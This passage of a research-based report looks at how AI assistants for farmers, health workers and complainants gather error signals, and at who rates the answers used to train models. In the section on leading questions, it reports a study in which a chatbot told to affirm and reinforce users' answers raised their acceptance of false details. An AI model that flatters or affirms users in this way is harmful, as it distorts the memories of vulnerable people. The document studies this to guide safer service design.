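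*The Moving Frontier* (Newhouse, Ramesh and de Silva, 2026) describes six years of the legal service's work on such tools. An earlier chatbot followed fixed rules and needed 268 conditional questions to cover disability discrimination law. Hear Me Out instead searches legal information for material relevant to the user's own account. It helped with more than 400 complaints in a six-month pilot, and 20,874 people visited the website between March and September 2026.

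Newhouse and colleagues, who work for or with the National Justice Project, report no figures on how many complaints succeeded or how closely the drafts matched what users meant. They say that accounts people write without guidance can be inaccurate or incomplete. They plan to prompt users for more detail before suggesting where to complain, and to connect some users with human help.

### When rewording changes the complaint

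A model that tidies up a complaint may also change its meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The models often changed the argument even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America wasn't ready for such cars. In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and it dropped the "perhaps."

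Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. In a complaint, this could hide whether the farmer or her nephew measured the dose.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on a chatbot took a neutral position 69% more often than those who had no chatbot. But people chose how much to rely on it, so those with weaker opinions may have used it more.

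Bank complaints are a closer match than essays. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite complaints from a US consumer database in 36 styles linked to age, place, education and social class, with instructions to keep every fact. Two other AI models then compared rewrites of 40 complaints with the originals. One flagged 3.3% of the rewrites for a factual change that could affect the remedy, and the other flagged 11.7%. The gap between the two figures shows that the checking is unreliable.

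Rewording a complaint can change an AI system's decision even if the facts stay the same. In Priest's tests, AI systems made different decisions about paying compensation for two versions of the same complaint 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Decisions still differed for some rewrites that neither checker had flagged.

The best argument for rewording complaints is that a standard style might protect people who write poorly. Complaints written in styles associated with less education and lower social status received slightly less generous remedies. Rewriting every complaint in a plain, polite style removed 94% of the education gap for GPT-4o mini, which remained about as sensitive to the facts as before. With another decision system, the same rewriting reversed two of the gaps between groups. The original gaps in how often people received money were all under half a percentage point, so rewording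 would make a service only slightly fairer and could change the facts of a complaint.

### Leading questions and careless confirmation

The questions can also change what a person remembers. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent video of a robbery. Some then answered a set of questions, five of which were misleading, such as one about the robbers' car when they had come on foot. The table shows how many of the five false details people accepted on average when tested afterwards.

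| Questioning after the video | False details accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8% |
| Written survey | 21.6% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that affirmed people's answers | 36.4% |

Chan and colleagues told the last chatbot to agree with people and reinforce their answers, so a careful service should do much less damage. But even the written survey doubled the rate, which suggests that the wording of questions matters whoever asks them. People with less chatbot experience were more susceptible, and many low-literacy users might be too.

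Asking "Was the dose too small?" is therefore risky, especially if the person tends to agree with whatever the assistant suggests. The assistant should first ask what happened, then offer choices that include "something else" and "I don't know." It should not praise an answer or add details to it.

Reading the report back may catch fewer mistakes than hoped. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. Sometimes the screen secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised the answer they had just rejected.

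Wu's participants were judging unfamiliar text, and nobody asked them to confirm their choice. The farmer knows how many capfuls she used, so she would probably notice a mistake about that, but she might not notice if the assistant had filed her complaint under the wrong heading. Asking "How much did you use?" a second time is a better check than "Is that right?", because she can't answer it just by agreeing. A team could test its read-back by giving volunteers summaries with one deliberate mistake, counting how many correct it, and explaining the test afterwards.

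### Keeping the recording and checking a sample

If every report includes the original audio, a reviewer can hear the complaint as it was before software transcribed or reworded it. But the reviewer must understand the speaker's language and have time to listen.

A recording can also identify a frightened user. Hear Me Out tells people not to enter personal details and keeps no identifiable information. A service with the same rule couldn't keep voice recordings, so it would have no audio to check its summaries against. One compromise is to restrict access to the audio and delete it once a reviewer has checked the report and resolved the complaint.

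People can also compare a random sample of finished reports with the recordings. If 5% of reports contained a serious change, a sample of 60 would include at least one such report about 95% of the time. Measuring the rate takes a larger sample. Even if reviewers checked 200 reports and found ten altered, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 9%. The service should sample each language separately, because a low overall rate could hide a high one in Maithili.

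Sampling shows how common the problem is but doesn't correct the reports that nobody checks. Reviewers should therefore have the audio for every report and listen to it before rejecting a complaint.

None of the experiments above tested either safeguard on spoken complaints. Priest's comparison of rewrites with originals comes closest, but it used written complaints and AI checkers. A direct test would give one group of experts the recording and the conversation, a second group only the AI's summary, and a third group all of these, then compare how often each group identified the error. If adding the summary didn't help experts identify the error, the service could leave it out and avoid the risk of changing the complaint.

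## Case reports from assistants for farmers and health workers

Existing assistants for farmers and health workers collect error signals in simpler ways than the guided complaint described above. Some services in the table were small trials, and one row combines five prototypes from the same program.

| Assistant | Users | Languages | Channel | Sources of error signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FarmerChat | Farmers and farm advisers in Kenya, India, Nigeria and Ethiopia | Seven, including Swahili, Hindi and Telugu | Messaging apps and its own app | Ratings, comments, question logs, phone surveys |
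| AIEP prototypes | Farmers in Kenya and Bihar | English, Swahili, Hindi | Phone lines, WhatsApp, apps | User tests and an outside phone survey |
| Farm Vaidya | Farmers in southeast India | Telugu | Voice, by mobile phone | Farmers and local experts |
| ASHABot | 20 village health workers and 15 nurse-midwives in Rajasthan, India | Hindi | WhatsApp, by text or voice | A poll, forwarded questions, interviews |
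| WaLLM | 96 people recruited from Pakistan, Sudan and African communities in the US | English | WhatsApp, text only | Corrections, rephrasing, a retry button |

### FarmerChat's little-used feedback feature

*Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) describes the first year of Digital Green's assistant, which launched in Kenya in October 2023. More than 15,000 people had asked it over 300,000 questions. Some were government extension agents or "lead farmers," who each support 15 to 30 others. The service has grown a great deal since then.

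In *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension*, High, Singh and Nemes (2026) studied the first year of the service, mainly in Kenya. Users could tap a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, give a star rating that flagged problems such as an incomplete answer, and add a comment. Few farmers responded, though the study gives no response rate, and open comments were hard to interpret. Namita Singh of Digital Green co-wrote both papers, so these findings come partly from the service's own staff.

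The early feedback was still useful because it revealed overly technical language, products farmers couldn't buy, and advice weakened by a government rule against naming commercial brands. But there was too little of it to guide changes to the service, so Digital Green began studying what farmers asked instead of how they rated the answers.

The question logs showed that the assistant failed to answer about a quarter of questions, and in two-thirds of those cases its documents lacked the information. Staff could then add material on the missing topics, and the organization shared the patterns with agricultural departments so that they could write advice on the pests and diseases farmers asked about most. The logs also showed that most users asked only one question per topic, and interviews suggested that they had trouble phrasing a second, so in February 2024 the team added follow-up questions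 that users could tap. At peak times these made up over 45% of interactions.

Question logs are much better for measuring demand than for finding errors. The farmer in Bihar who got a third of the right dose would appear in them as one more person asking about pests on green gram. The logs also overrepresent frequent users, since 35% of users asked nearly 80% of the questions. GPT-4 rated 53% of questions from the most active 5% of users as clear, while questions from everyone else were more often only "somewhat clear." One user typed just "Coffee spraying." This can be counted as a question about coffee, but nobody can tell whether the user wanted a dose, a date or a product name.

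In August 2024, Digital Green added short phone surveys every two weeks, and Singh and colleagues report results from the first two rounds, each with 20 users. Three users were dissatisfied in the first round and none in the second. The surveys covered only people who had asked a question within the past month, which excluded anyone who had given up on the service earlier. Satisfied users still had requests, including more training, menus in local languages and an offline version.

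After these surveys and earlier interviews and focus groups, the team simplified the interface, added suggested opening questions, made 20- to 30-second tutorials, and expanded the content to cover markets and crop calendars. It also made endorsements from bodies such as Kenya's agriculture ministry more prominent. That last change makes farmers more willing to trust the advice, which is good when the advice is right but also makes errors harder to notice.

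### The AIEP prototypes and Farm Vaidya

The Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP) was a program that the Gates Foundation funded and the German development agency GIZ ran. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, describe the five prototypes that its teams built between late 2023 and early 2025:

- **dynAg**, an app and phone line for Bihar, led by the crop research centers IRRI and CIMMYT
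- **FarmerChat**, for which Digital Green's partners also piloted a phone line
- **Tech4Her**, which the farm company DeHaat and the consultancy Dalberg designed for women farmers and the advisers who work with them
- **a phone service by Viamo and partners**, which two organizations tested with farmers from their own networks in Kenya and Bihar
- **a WhatsApp assistant in Kenya**, developed by Opportunity International, Safaricom's DigiFarm and the company Gooey.ai from a version that 150 people had tried in Malawi

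A phone service suits people without smartphones, but it can't show them a picture or let them scroll back to check a dose. Speech also adds delay. The software typically takes five to eight seconds to transcribe a Swahili question, translate it into English, draft an answer from stored documents, translate the answer back and read it aloud. To shorten the delay, many teams used software that cuts silence out of recordings, and dynAg added a noise filter to improve transcription.

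The program's main shared source of feedback was a survey of more than 800 farmers by the research company 60 Decibels. Farmers who wouldn't recommend a service mainly cited incomplete or irrelevant information. A third said some of the information was not easy to understand, and farmers with less schooling said this more often. Half of those who hadn't applied the advice blamed a lack of money or of the recommended supplies, which an assistant can't fix by explaining the same advice more clearly.

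Farm Vaidya is a startup whose voice agent answers Telugu-speaking farmers over their mobile phones. In April, Babu and Ramadugo (2026) published their lessons from its development in *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, through CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centers. They stress speech recognition, local farming terms and natural conversation, and say long-term success depends partly on feedback from farmers and local experts. The published summary draws these lessons from one project and doesn't measure how much any of them helped.

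### ASHABot's forwarded questions

India has nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs, who visit families in their villages and advise them on pregnancy, vaccination and child care. They start with three or four weeks of training and earn a fee for each task. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) tested an assistant for ASHAs in one district of Rajasthan with the nonprofit Khushi Baby. It ran on GPT-4 and drew its answers from documents that doctors had checked.

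Much of the correction took place before any ASHA used the assistant. Khushi Baby's staff asked it 374 questions and marked nine answers as inaccurate. Three of the errors came from inconsistencies in government-approved documents, including on dosage, and the team overrode them with answers that doctors had verified. Staff also found the assistant's Hindi "too pure," so the team switched to a different translation system. Speech recognition often transcribed Antara, an injectable contraceptive, as "Anna," which was fixed with a small dictionary of such mistakes.

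During the 107-day trial, one answer in five came with a poll on whether it was helpful. ASHAs who replied said yes 95.7% of the time. A second feedback route went through nurse-midwives, who supervise ASHAs and have 18 months of training. If the assistant couldn't find an answer in its documents, it told the ASHA so and forwarded her question to several nurse-midwives. Once at least three of them had given matching answers, it sent her their answer. Doctors on the research team could then approve it for permanent use.

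The assistant failed to answer 264 medical questions and sent the nurse-midwives 6,915 requests for help. The nurse-midwives accepted 1,491 of the requests, about 22%, and reached agreement on only 19 questions, after an average of 59 hours. By then the ASHAs had usually found the answer elsewhere.

The nurse-midwives explained why in interviews. They were busy, and most felt they had no incentive to do the extra work. Some questions lacked essential details, such as whether a dose was for the mother or the newborn, and the nurse-midwives had no way to ask for them. Several feared exposing gaps in their knowledge, so they ignored a question rather than reply "I don't know." They also wanted to learn whether their answers were right, but the assistant thanked them in the same words whatever they wrote.

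It helped that the nurse-midwives got the recording as well as the transcript when an ASHA asked a question by voice. In one case the software had turned *vajan* (weight) into *bhajan* (devotional song), and they understood the question by listening to the recording. But they were reluctant to play recordings in public, which limits how much a service can rely on them. ASHAs could see the faulty transcripts whenever the assistant failed to answer. This let them correct a misheard question, but made some afraid to ask anything important by voice.

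### WaLLM's unchallenged errors

*WaLLM* (Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues, 2025) describes a general assistant that researchers ran on WhatsApp for 15 months. The paper studies its first 96 users, who asked most often about health. They had no training, and they could show doubt by correcting the assistant, rephrasing a question or tapping a "Get Better Answer" button, which called on a stronger model.

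The researchers assessed the answers to a sample of about 360 questions and found 9% (roughly 32) unacceptable. Users showed no sign of doubting nearly two-thirds of these. Most of the unchallenged errors came well into a person's use of the service, so they weren't simply the result of people trying it out. The wrong answers tended to be about news, products, local matters and the assistant itself. Eight regular users sent over 80% of the typed questions, so the sample reflects their use more than that of the other 88 users.

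These users could read and type English, and they could register doubt with a single tap. People who hear an answer once over a shared phone would probably challenge even fewer errors. WaLLM's developers regularly changed its model, but they did so to keep up with new releases and reduce costs. WhatsApp has since restricted general-purpose assistants from outside companies, which shows that a service can lose its feedback channel because of another company's decision.

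### High ratings from people who can't check the answer

Farmers rated the agricultural assistants highly. For 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), interviewers phoned 450 Kenyan users and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the service. The Net Promoter Score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. FarmerChat scored 63 (67% minus 4%), and the AIEP services averaged 60.

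The Bangalore experiments showed that people tend to be kind about a product when they think the person asking has a stake in it. The best argument that politeness doesn't fully explain FarmerChat's score is the comparison with other services. 60 Decibels asks the same question about many farm services, and similar advisory services in East Africa score 35 on average. If farmers were equally polite about all of them, FarmerChat's lead would still reflect real approval. This inference seems fair, although FarmerChat is free and new to most of its users, and its users may differ from those of the other services.

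Farmers were more critical when the questions were more specific. Only 10% said they had experienced any challenge with FarmerChat, yet 36% hadn't found all of its information easy to understand, and 59% named something to improve. Women rated the service higher than men did (75 against 57), even though fewer of them found everything easy to understand. 60 Decibels points to the in-person training that more women had received. The training may well have made the service more useful to them, but meeting the staff may also have made them more reluctant to criticize it.

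The survey also underrepresents people who struggle with text. Just over half of the respondents had been to a university or polytechnic, and only 1% had no schooling. When asked which features were most useful, 80% chose typed search and 19% chose voice. In the AIEP study, 30% of participants had a degree or similar qualification. Neither study's results can show that low-literacy farmers are satisfied.

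It is also unclear how the farmers who didn't respond felt. The response rate in Kenya was 19%, so interviewers must have approached about 2,400 people to get 450 interviews. The published 4% margin of error accounts for chance in drawing the sample, but not for differences between people who took part and people who didn't. If 40% of those who didn't take part had experienced problems, for example, the true share would be 34% instead of 10%.

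Farmers' approval wouldn't show that the advice was accurate even if they all answered honestly. In the Kenyan survey, 61% of farmers said that most or all of the advice was new to them, and 82% of those asked called it very trustworthy. Someone hearing a recommendation for the first time has little to compare it with, and a harvest is a poor test, as the study of fertilizer in East Africa suggested. The survey's measure of "meaningful use," on which FarmerChat scored 61% against a Kenyan benchmark of 27%, has the same weakness. Despite its name, it combines three opinions: whether farmers would recommend the service, whether it met their needs, and whether it improved their season.

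The ASHAs had more training than most farmers, and they began by testing ASHABot with questions they could already answer. As it answered these correctly, they checked it less. The assistant answered 1,348 medical questions during the trial. If it made errors at the same rate as in the staff's earlier test (nine in 299 answers), about 40 of those answers were inaccurate. The true number may be lower, because the team had fixed some faults and the assistant itself had suggested most of the questions. But in interviews with 18 ASHAs, only one recalled any conflict between its answers and what she knew. She described two, and according to Ramjee and colleagues, the assistant was right both times.

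### Expert review of sampled answers

If users can't spot an error, someone with the right knowledge has to look for it. Reviewers found all the errors that users had not challenged in WaLLM's sample, and ASHABot's testers found mistakes in official documents that no health worker would have had reason to doubt.

Experts don't always agree, however. Two doctors scored separate sets of ASHABot's answers before the trial, and their average accuracy scores were 94% and 85%. The samples were small and may have differed in difficulty, so the gap doesn't prove that one doctor was stricter. A service could check by having both doctors score some of the same answers.

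An AI system can check far more answers than a doctor can, but it may not check whether they are correct. Singh and colleagues used a language model to break FarmerChat's answers into separate statements and compare each one with the documents the assistant had used. Nearly 80% of answers scored well. This test catches statements the assistant invented, but it would miss a wrong dose copied from a source document.

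Random samples also miss rare problems. If one answer in a thousand contains a particular wrong dose, a review of 200 answers has only an 18% chance of including it. Reviewers can raise that chance by sampling extra answers that mention doses.

Some failures don't show up in the text. If software mishears a question, a reviewer who reads only the transcript may approve a good answer to something the farmer never asked. Advice can also be correct but useless. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) is testing FarmerChat in India and Kenya, and according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*, IFPRI's reviewers also consider whether a farmer could afford the recommendation, find the supplies locally and do the work. A reviewer in a distant office would need help from local people to judge these things.

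### Questions passed to human experts

ASHABot forwarded a question to experts only if it couldn't find an answer. The forwarded questions show maintainers where the documents have gaps, and experts don't have to check every answer. Forwarding can't catch a confident mistake, because the assistant doesn't forward a question once it has found an answer, even a wrong one. A low number of forwarded questions could therefore mean that an assistant answers most questions correctly or that it answers many it should have forwarded.

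The experts' time is the other limit. Ramjee and colleagues suggest setting a daily maximum for each expert and letting users correct a garbled question before it goes to anyone. A service could also pay the experts, let them ask for missing details, and show them one another's replies, as the nurse-midwives requested. Requiring three matching answers protects users from one person's mistake, but delay can also be dangerous. An urgent question about a newborn shouldn't wait 59 hours for a vote, so a service should send such questions straight to a doctor or clinic.

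### Follow-up calls about what happened

The most useful part of the Kenyan survey covered what farmers did after using FarmerChat. 60 Decibels obtained each user's last three questions and the answers, but interviewers saw only the questions. They asked whether the farmer remembered a question and what she had done as a result, and analysts later compared her account with the advice in the log. The farmer couldn't simply agree with the interviewer, because the interviewer never mentioned the recommendation.

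Of the 450 farmers, 432 remembered at least one question and 282 said they had acted on the answer. Their actions fully matched the advice in 39% of those cases, partly matched it in 41% and didn't match it in 20%. So only about 110 farmers, a quarter of those interviewed, did exactly what the assistant recommended. But 96% said in response to the survey's "way of farming" question that the assistant had improved their farming.

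Individual cases show that farmers can credit an assistant with things it didn't recommend. One farmer asked how many meals a day a dairy cow should have, and FarmerChat recommended two or three balanced meals. He increased the feed from 50 to 70 kilograms a day, added young maize plants, and said that milk production rose from 18 to 22 liters. He was pleased, but the answer hadn't told him to give more feed. In another case, the assistant suggested setting up a unit to rear black soldier flies, but the farmer bought pesticides.

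Mismatches like these can reveal advice that people misunderstood, couldn't afford or had good reason to reject. But the comparison measures only whether farmers followed the advice, not whether it was right. If the farmer in Bihar had taken part, she would have counted as a complete match, since she used exactly the dose the assistant gave her. To catch that error, the analysts would also have had to check the assistant's answer against the label.

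Calls also take a long time, with the Kenyan interviews averaging 40 minutes. A service looking only for errors could ask a few factual questions instead, but it would still miss people who don't pick up and people who got the advice secondhand. In Kenya, 79% of the farmers had shared FarmerChat's advice within the past month, and 35% of those had shared it with more than ten people. The people they told would appear in the log only if they also used the service.

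### Reports from intermediaries

An intermediary may be the only link between the service and people who get its advice secondhand. A lead farmer who hears about the same problem from several neighbors can notice a pattern that no single farmer would see, and may know whether the nearest shop stocks a product. Some lead farmers told Singh and colleagues that they tried the advice on their own land before passing it on. This can catch bad advice early, at least for crops they grow.

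Intermediaries also notice problems with how answers are presented that their neighbors may be embarrassed to mention. One lead farmer asked the developers not to "use a lot of mathematics in the response," because some farmers had never been to school. A dose given per hectare may be correct, but a farmer who has to convert it for half an acre and a 15-liter sprayer could easily make a mistake.

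They are much less dependable when the report would expose their own mistakes. One ASHA told the researchers that in a crowded, chaotic session she had mixed up the vaccines for two babies, aged two and a half and three and a half months. She said she kept some questions from nurse-midwives and doctors, and other ASHAs described being scolded for not knowing basic things. She asked ASHABot, which told her that the babies could have the missed vaccines the following month. She was relieved, and said she would otherwise have gone back to the children's homes again and again to check on them.

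Because the assistant was private, she could admit the mistake to it, and the log recorded an event that her supervisors might never have heard about. But the visits that would have revealed any harm didn't happen, because the assistant had reassured her. The babies' parents had the most reason to complain, but they didn't use the assistant and may not have known that anything had happened.

People do report some problems. Another ASHA reported a nurse-midwife to a doctor for giving a deworming drug to a woman three months pregnant, when it was usually given in the sixth month. But the mistake was someone else's, which is probably easier to report than one's own. A pesticide dealer might similarly have little reason to report advice that leads farmers to buy too much pesticide.

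The ASHABot team sensibly kept the ASHAs' conversations from their supervisors, but this didn't reassure everyone. One woman deleted a question about menstruation because she thought a male field worker was writing the replies, and another avoided asking about domestic violence in case someone traced the question to her. If a government used the log of these conversations to judge performance, the ASHA with the vaccines might not have told the assistant either.

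A service could tell workers in advance that a doctor will see any message describing possible harm to a patient, and that the purpose is to treat the patient, not to punish the worker. Some workers would still stay silent, so someone outside their chain of command could occasionally call the families they visit. These calls would reveal some of what the workers leave out.

The table compares how well each method would probably find five kinds of problem. The entries are judgments based on the cases above, because none of the projects compared the methods directly.

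| Problem | Expert review | Questions passed to experts | Follow-up call | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose in a common answer | Likely | No, because the assistant answers | Only if staff also check the label | Possible, if several people have trouble |
| Wrong dose in a rare answer | Unlikely in a small sample | No | Only if that user gets a call | Unlikely |
| No information on a crop or illness | Likely | Likely | Possible | Likely |
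| Recommended product not sold nearby | Only with local knowledge | No | Likely | Likely |
| Health worker's own mistake | Only if she told the assistant | Unlikely | Only if someone calls the family | Unlikely |

Expert review and follow-up calls are the best pair for a service that can run only two feedback channels. Expert review can find errors that users don't notice, and follow-up calls can find answers that seem correct in writing but fail in practice. Forwarding adds little unless the experts have time to reply.

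### Participatory design and its critics

In all of these methods, the service's staff decide what to look for. In participatory design, the people who will use a system help decide what it does. The projects above involved users in many ways, but usually in a narrower role.

Digital Green held focus groups with 219 people in Kenya, watched seven users try the app, and spent six to eight hours at a time observing others at work. Its staff then chose what to change. IFPRI's current tests include co-design workshops where farmers comment on clarity, trust, tone, cultural fit and ease of use. With ASHABot, nurse-midwives could go further and write answers that could become part of the service, though doctors had the final say and the nurse-midwives got little in return.

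*Rethinking digital inclusion* (Jones-Garcia, Singaraju and colleagues) argues that access and ease of use aren't enough, because a farmer may fully understand an assistant and still have no influence over which problems it addresses or whose knowledge it draws on. The paper calls for farmers to help define the problem from the start. It also objects to blaming low use on a lack of trust, since farmers may have reasonably concluded that the tool isn't useful. *Asking the right questions* (Jones-Garcia, Davis and Singaraju) adds that smallholders' needs have often been among the last considered when new farm technologies arrive.

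Critics of participatory AI complain that developers often consult people and then do what they had already planned. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane and colleagues warn that organizations can co-opt participation for their own ends, and they ask who its main beneficiaries should be. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), by Delgado and colleagues, distinguishes consulting people from giving them real control and finds that current practice is mostly closer to consultation. Ramjee and colleagues cite that paper when they warn against tokenism in any larger version of ASHABot. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), Suresh and colleagues argue that scale is also a problem, because no affected community can meaningfully shape a model meant to serve everyone.

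FarmerChat's record partly supports the critics. High and colleagues say that generic advice and difficult language were relatively easy to improve, but that the service still too often recommends supplies without accounting for whether farmers can get them. Users asked for an offline version in 2024, and some were still asking in the 2025 survey. A few of the least satisfied farmers wanted more contact with Digital Green's staff in person, a request that bears on whether an app is the right kind of help at all. The changes users did get, such as simpler menus and suggested questions, fitted a plan to build an AI assistant.

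The best reply is that consultation can still correct errors, which is what most users need from it. To fix a wrong dose, someone has to report it and someone has to check the label, and a vote among farmers wouldn't make the answer more accurate. Developers also can't meet some demands. Digital Green can't repeal a ministry's rule about brand names or stock a village shop. Fuller participation also takes time, and the nurse-midwives' experience shows what happens when a project asks busy people for unpaid work. Suresh and colleagues themselves recommend focusing on the local level, where people can shape how a particular field or service uses a general model.

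This reply is persuasive about facts such as doses but weaker about what counts as an error. An answer that recommends a product nobody sells within 50 kilometers would pass a check against the official documents, but a farmer would call it a failure. Somebody has to decide whether reviewers should mark it wrong, and how urgently they should fix it compared with a spelling mistake or a missing crop. Digital Green's review queue, for instance, prioritizes common questions and uncertain answers, but a farmer with an unusual crop might want a different order.

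Farmers could help make decisions like these without understanding how a language model works. A service could pay a small panel that includes people who can't read, play them recordings of disputed answers, and let them set the rules for what reviewers treat as a fault. Agronomists would still set the doses. To guard against tokenism, the service would commit in advance to following the panel's rules or explaining publicly each time it didn't.

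## Who rates the answers used in training

A farm service usually builds on a language model that another company trained partly on the judgments of paid raters. If none of those raters has trouble reading, the model learns to give answers that suit people who can follow a long paragraph and check a label. Even if the farm service hears every complaint, it has to correct those answers afterwards.

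### What developers have published about raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives one of the most detailed profiles of raters. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. In a survey of these raters, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or older. Half were men and 44% were women. Almost 90% had a university degree, and all had at least a high school diploma. The percentages fit about 19 respondents, so the profile may leave out half of the team.

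Other early projects used narrower groups. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes the raters for DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow. All were UK residents whose first language was English, and 81% were white. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI's raters for an earlier summarization project were more likely to be white and American. It also says that groups affected by a model should be among its raters.

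Later researchers deliberately collected broader sets of ratings. PRISM, from 2024, records the background of each person who scored its chatbot answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta's Community Alignment dataset and compares it with PRISM and the comparison data Anthropic released in 2022 for training helpful and harmless assistants. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports that Anthropic's raters were largely white.

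| Dataset | Raters | Data not in English | Background | How raters qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 | Under 4% | Mostly from Southeast Asia, Bangladesh and the US | Screening test |
| Anthropic (2022) | 115 | 0% | Largely white | Quality of their written conversations |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 1% | Several countries; 473 balanced to match the US and UK | Self-selected |
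| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | 66% | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India; 2,215 balanced within countries | Training, attention tests and audits |

"Balanced" here refers only to age, gender and ethnicity. OpenAssistant, a public multilingual dataset from 2023, is mostly in English and Spanish, and Zhang and colleagues call its raters unrepresentative.

The older rows describe past practice, and outsiders can't tell how well any row matches the raters behind today's leading models because developers don't publish the mix of human and AI judgments they use. Some projects have turned to more qualified people. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) mentions "super raters," whom developers use to keep quality high, and Meta paid the Community Alignment raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

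The philosopher Steve Coyne notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) that AI judges cost much less than human raters and do about as well or better on benchmarks. In one version, developers write a set of principles and a language model decides which answers follow them. People with low literacy could then have a say by helping to write the principles. But the AI judge's own training still affects its decisions, and developers often check it against human ratings, so it can miss whatever those raters missed.

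### How selection excludes people who read poorly

The ordinary steps of hiring raters exclude people with low literacy, whether or not developers intend it. OpenAI recruited candidates through online agencies and gave them a written test. Coyne reports that the researchers used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff. The researchers also scored candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts. Those who passed got detailed written instructions, asked questions in a chat room, and ranked four to nine answers at a time. The farmer in Bihar, who can read only numbers and her own name, couldn't have completed any of these steps.

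She would still have been excluded without the agreement test. Anthropic didn't filter its raters by agreement, but chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their written conversations. According to the survey of language models, raters are generally expected to have a suitable education and excellent English.

Community Alignment let many people take part in a language other than English, such as Hindi, but they still had to read and write it. Raters chose among four answers on a screen, wrote every prompt after the first turn themselves, and explained 44% of their choices in writing. Zhang and colleagues didn't balance the training dataset on education, although they also surveyed a separate group of 15,000 people who matched each country's population on education, age and gender.

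It isn't clear that the benefits of strict screening outweigh this drawback. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters from the same agencies without giving them the screening test. These raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. The test was meant to find people who could recognize harmful text, and it may have done that, but it evidently wasn't necessary for consistent judgments. The unscreened raters were still online contractors who read English, so the comparison doesn't show how low-literacy raters would do.

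The selection of prompts excludes people too. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers who tried OpenAI's models on its website, and the waiting list for access had begun with the company's own employees. OpenAI instructed raters to skip prompts with a very unclear task. A question like "Coffee spraying," which one FarmerChat user typed, might therefore never have reached the training data.

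Some projects ask raters to stand in for other people. OpenAI looked for contractors who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. For *CommunityBench* (2026), three experts proficient in English read profiles of online communities and judged which answers suited each community. A well-informed outsider may be able to tell what would offend a group, but a graduate finds it harder to tell whether "2 milliliters per liter" would confuse someone who measures insecticide in capfuls, because the graduate understands the phrase without effort.

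None of the rater profiles above includes reading ability. Education is the nearest substitute, but a rough one, since some people with little schooling read well and some with more schooling don't. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people label the relation between two statements, asked its 21 annotators directly to rate their English reading and writing on a six-point scale. They averaged 5.7 for reading, and nobody chose less than 5. These were university students and researchers doing a different task from rating chatbot answers, but the same question would be easy to add when collecting a preference dataset. A written form would still miss people who can't read it, so a recruiter would do better to have candidates read a short sentence aloud.

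### Giving underrepresented raters more weight

If a pool includes low-literacy raters but too few of them, a developer can count each one more heavily. The usual formula is:

weight = population share / sample share

Suppose low-literacy people are 20% of an assistant's users but only 20 of its 1,000 raters, or 2%. Each of those 20 raters gets a weight of 0.20/0.02 = 10, and each of the other 980 gets 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82.

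Suppose the raters compare two correct answers, one giving an insecticide dose in capfuls and the other in milliliters per liter. Of the 20 low-literacy raters, 18 prefer the capful answer, but only 441 of the other 980 raters do. If all votes count equally, the capful answer loses with 45.9% of the vote. If the votes are weighted so that the low-literacy raters make up 20% of the total, it wins with 54%.

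That win depends on very few people. If five of the 20 had chosen differently, the capful answer would have lost with 49%. Statisticians measure this problem with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 377, so although the developer paid 1,000 raters, the weighted result is roughly as precise as one from 377 equally weighted raters.

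If the pool has no low-literacy raters, the formula divides 0.20 by zero and can't produce a weight. If raters had to pass a written test to join, giving extra weight to those with little schooling instead would mostly increase the influence of people who read well. The pool would then look representative but still include nobody like the farmer.

Weighting also requires knowing who made each choice. Anthropic's public data doesn't identify individual raters, so nobody can reweight it by group. In OpenAI's InstructGPT data, only one contractor judged most comparisons, so it's hard to tell a difference between groups from one person's mistake. Community Alignment is more useful for this because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

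### A panel chosen by lottery

Some citizens' assemblies choose their members by sortition, a lottery among volunteers that also fills quotas for age, gender and other traits. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied this method to PRISM, with quotas matching US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Its algorithm ran a lottery over panels that met the quotas, with odds set to make the least likely person's chance of selection as large as possible.

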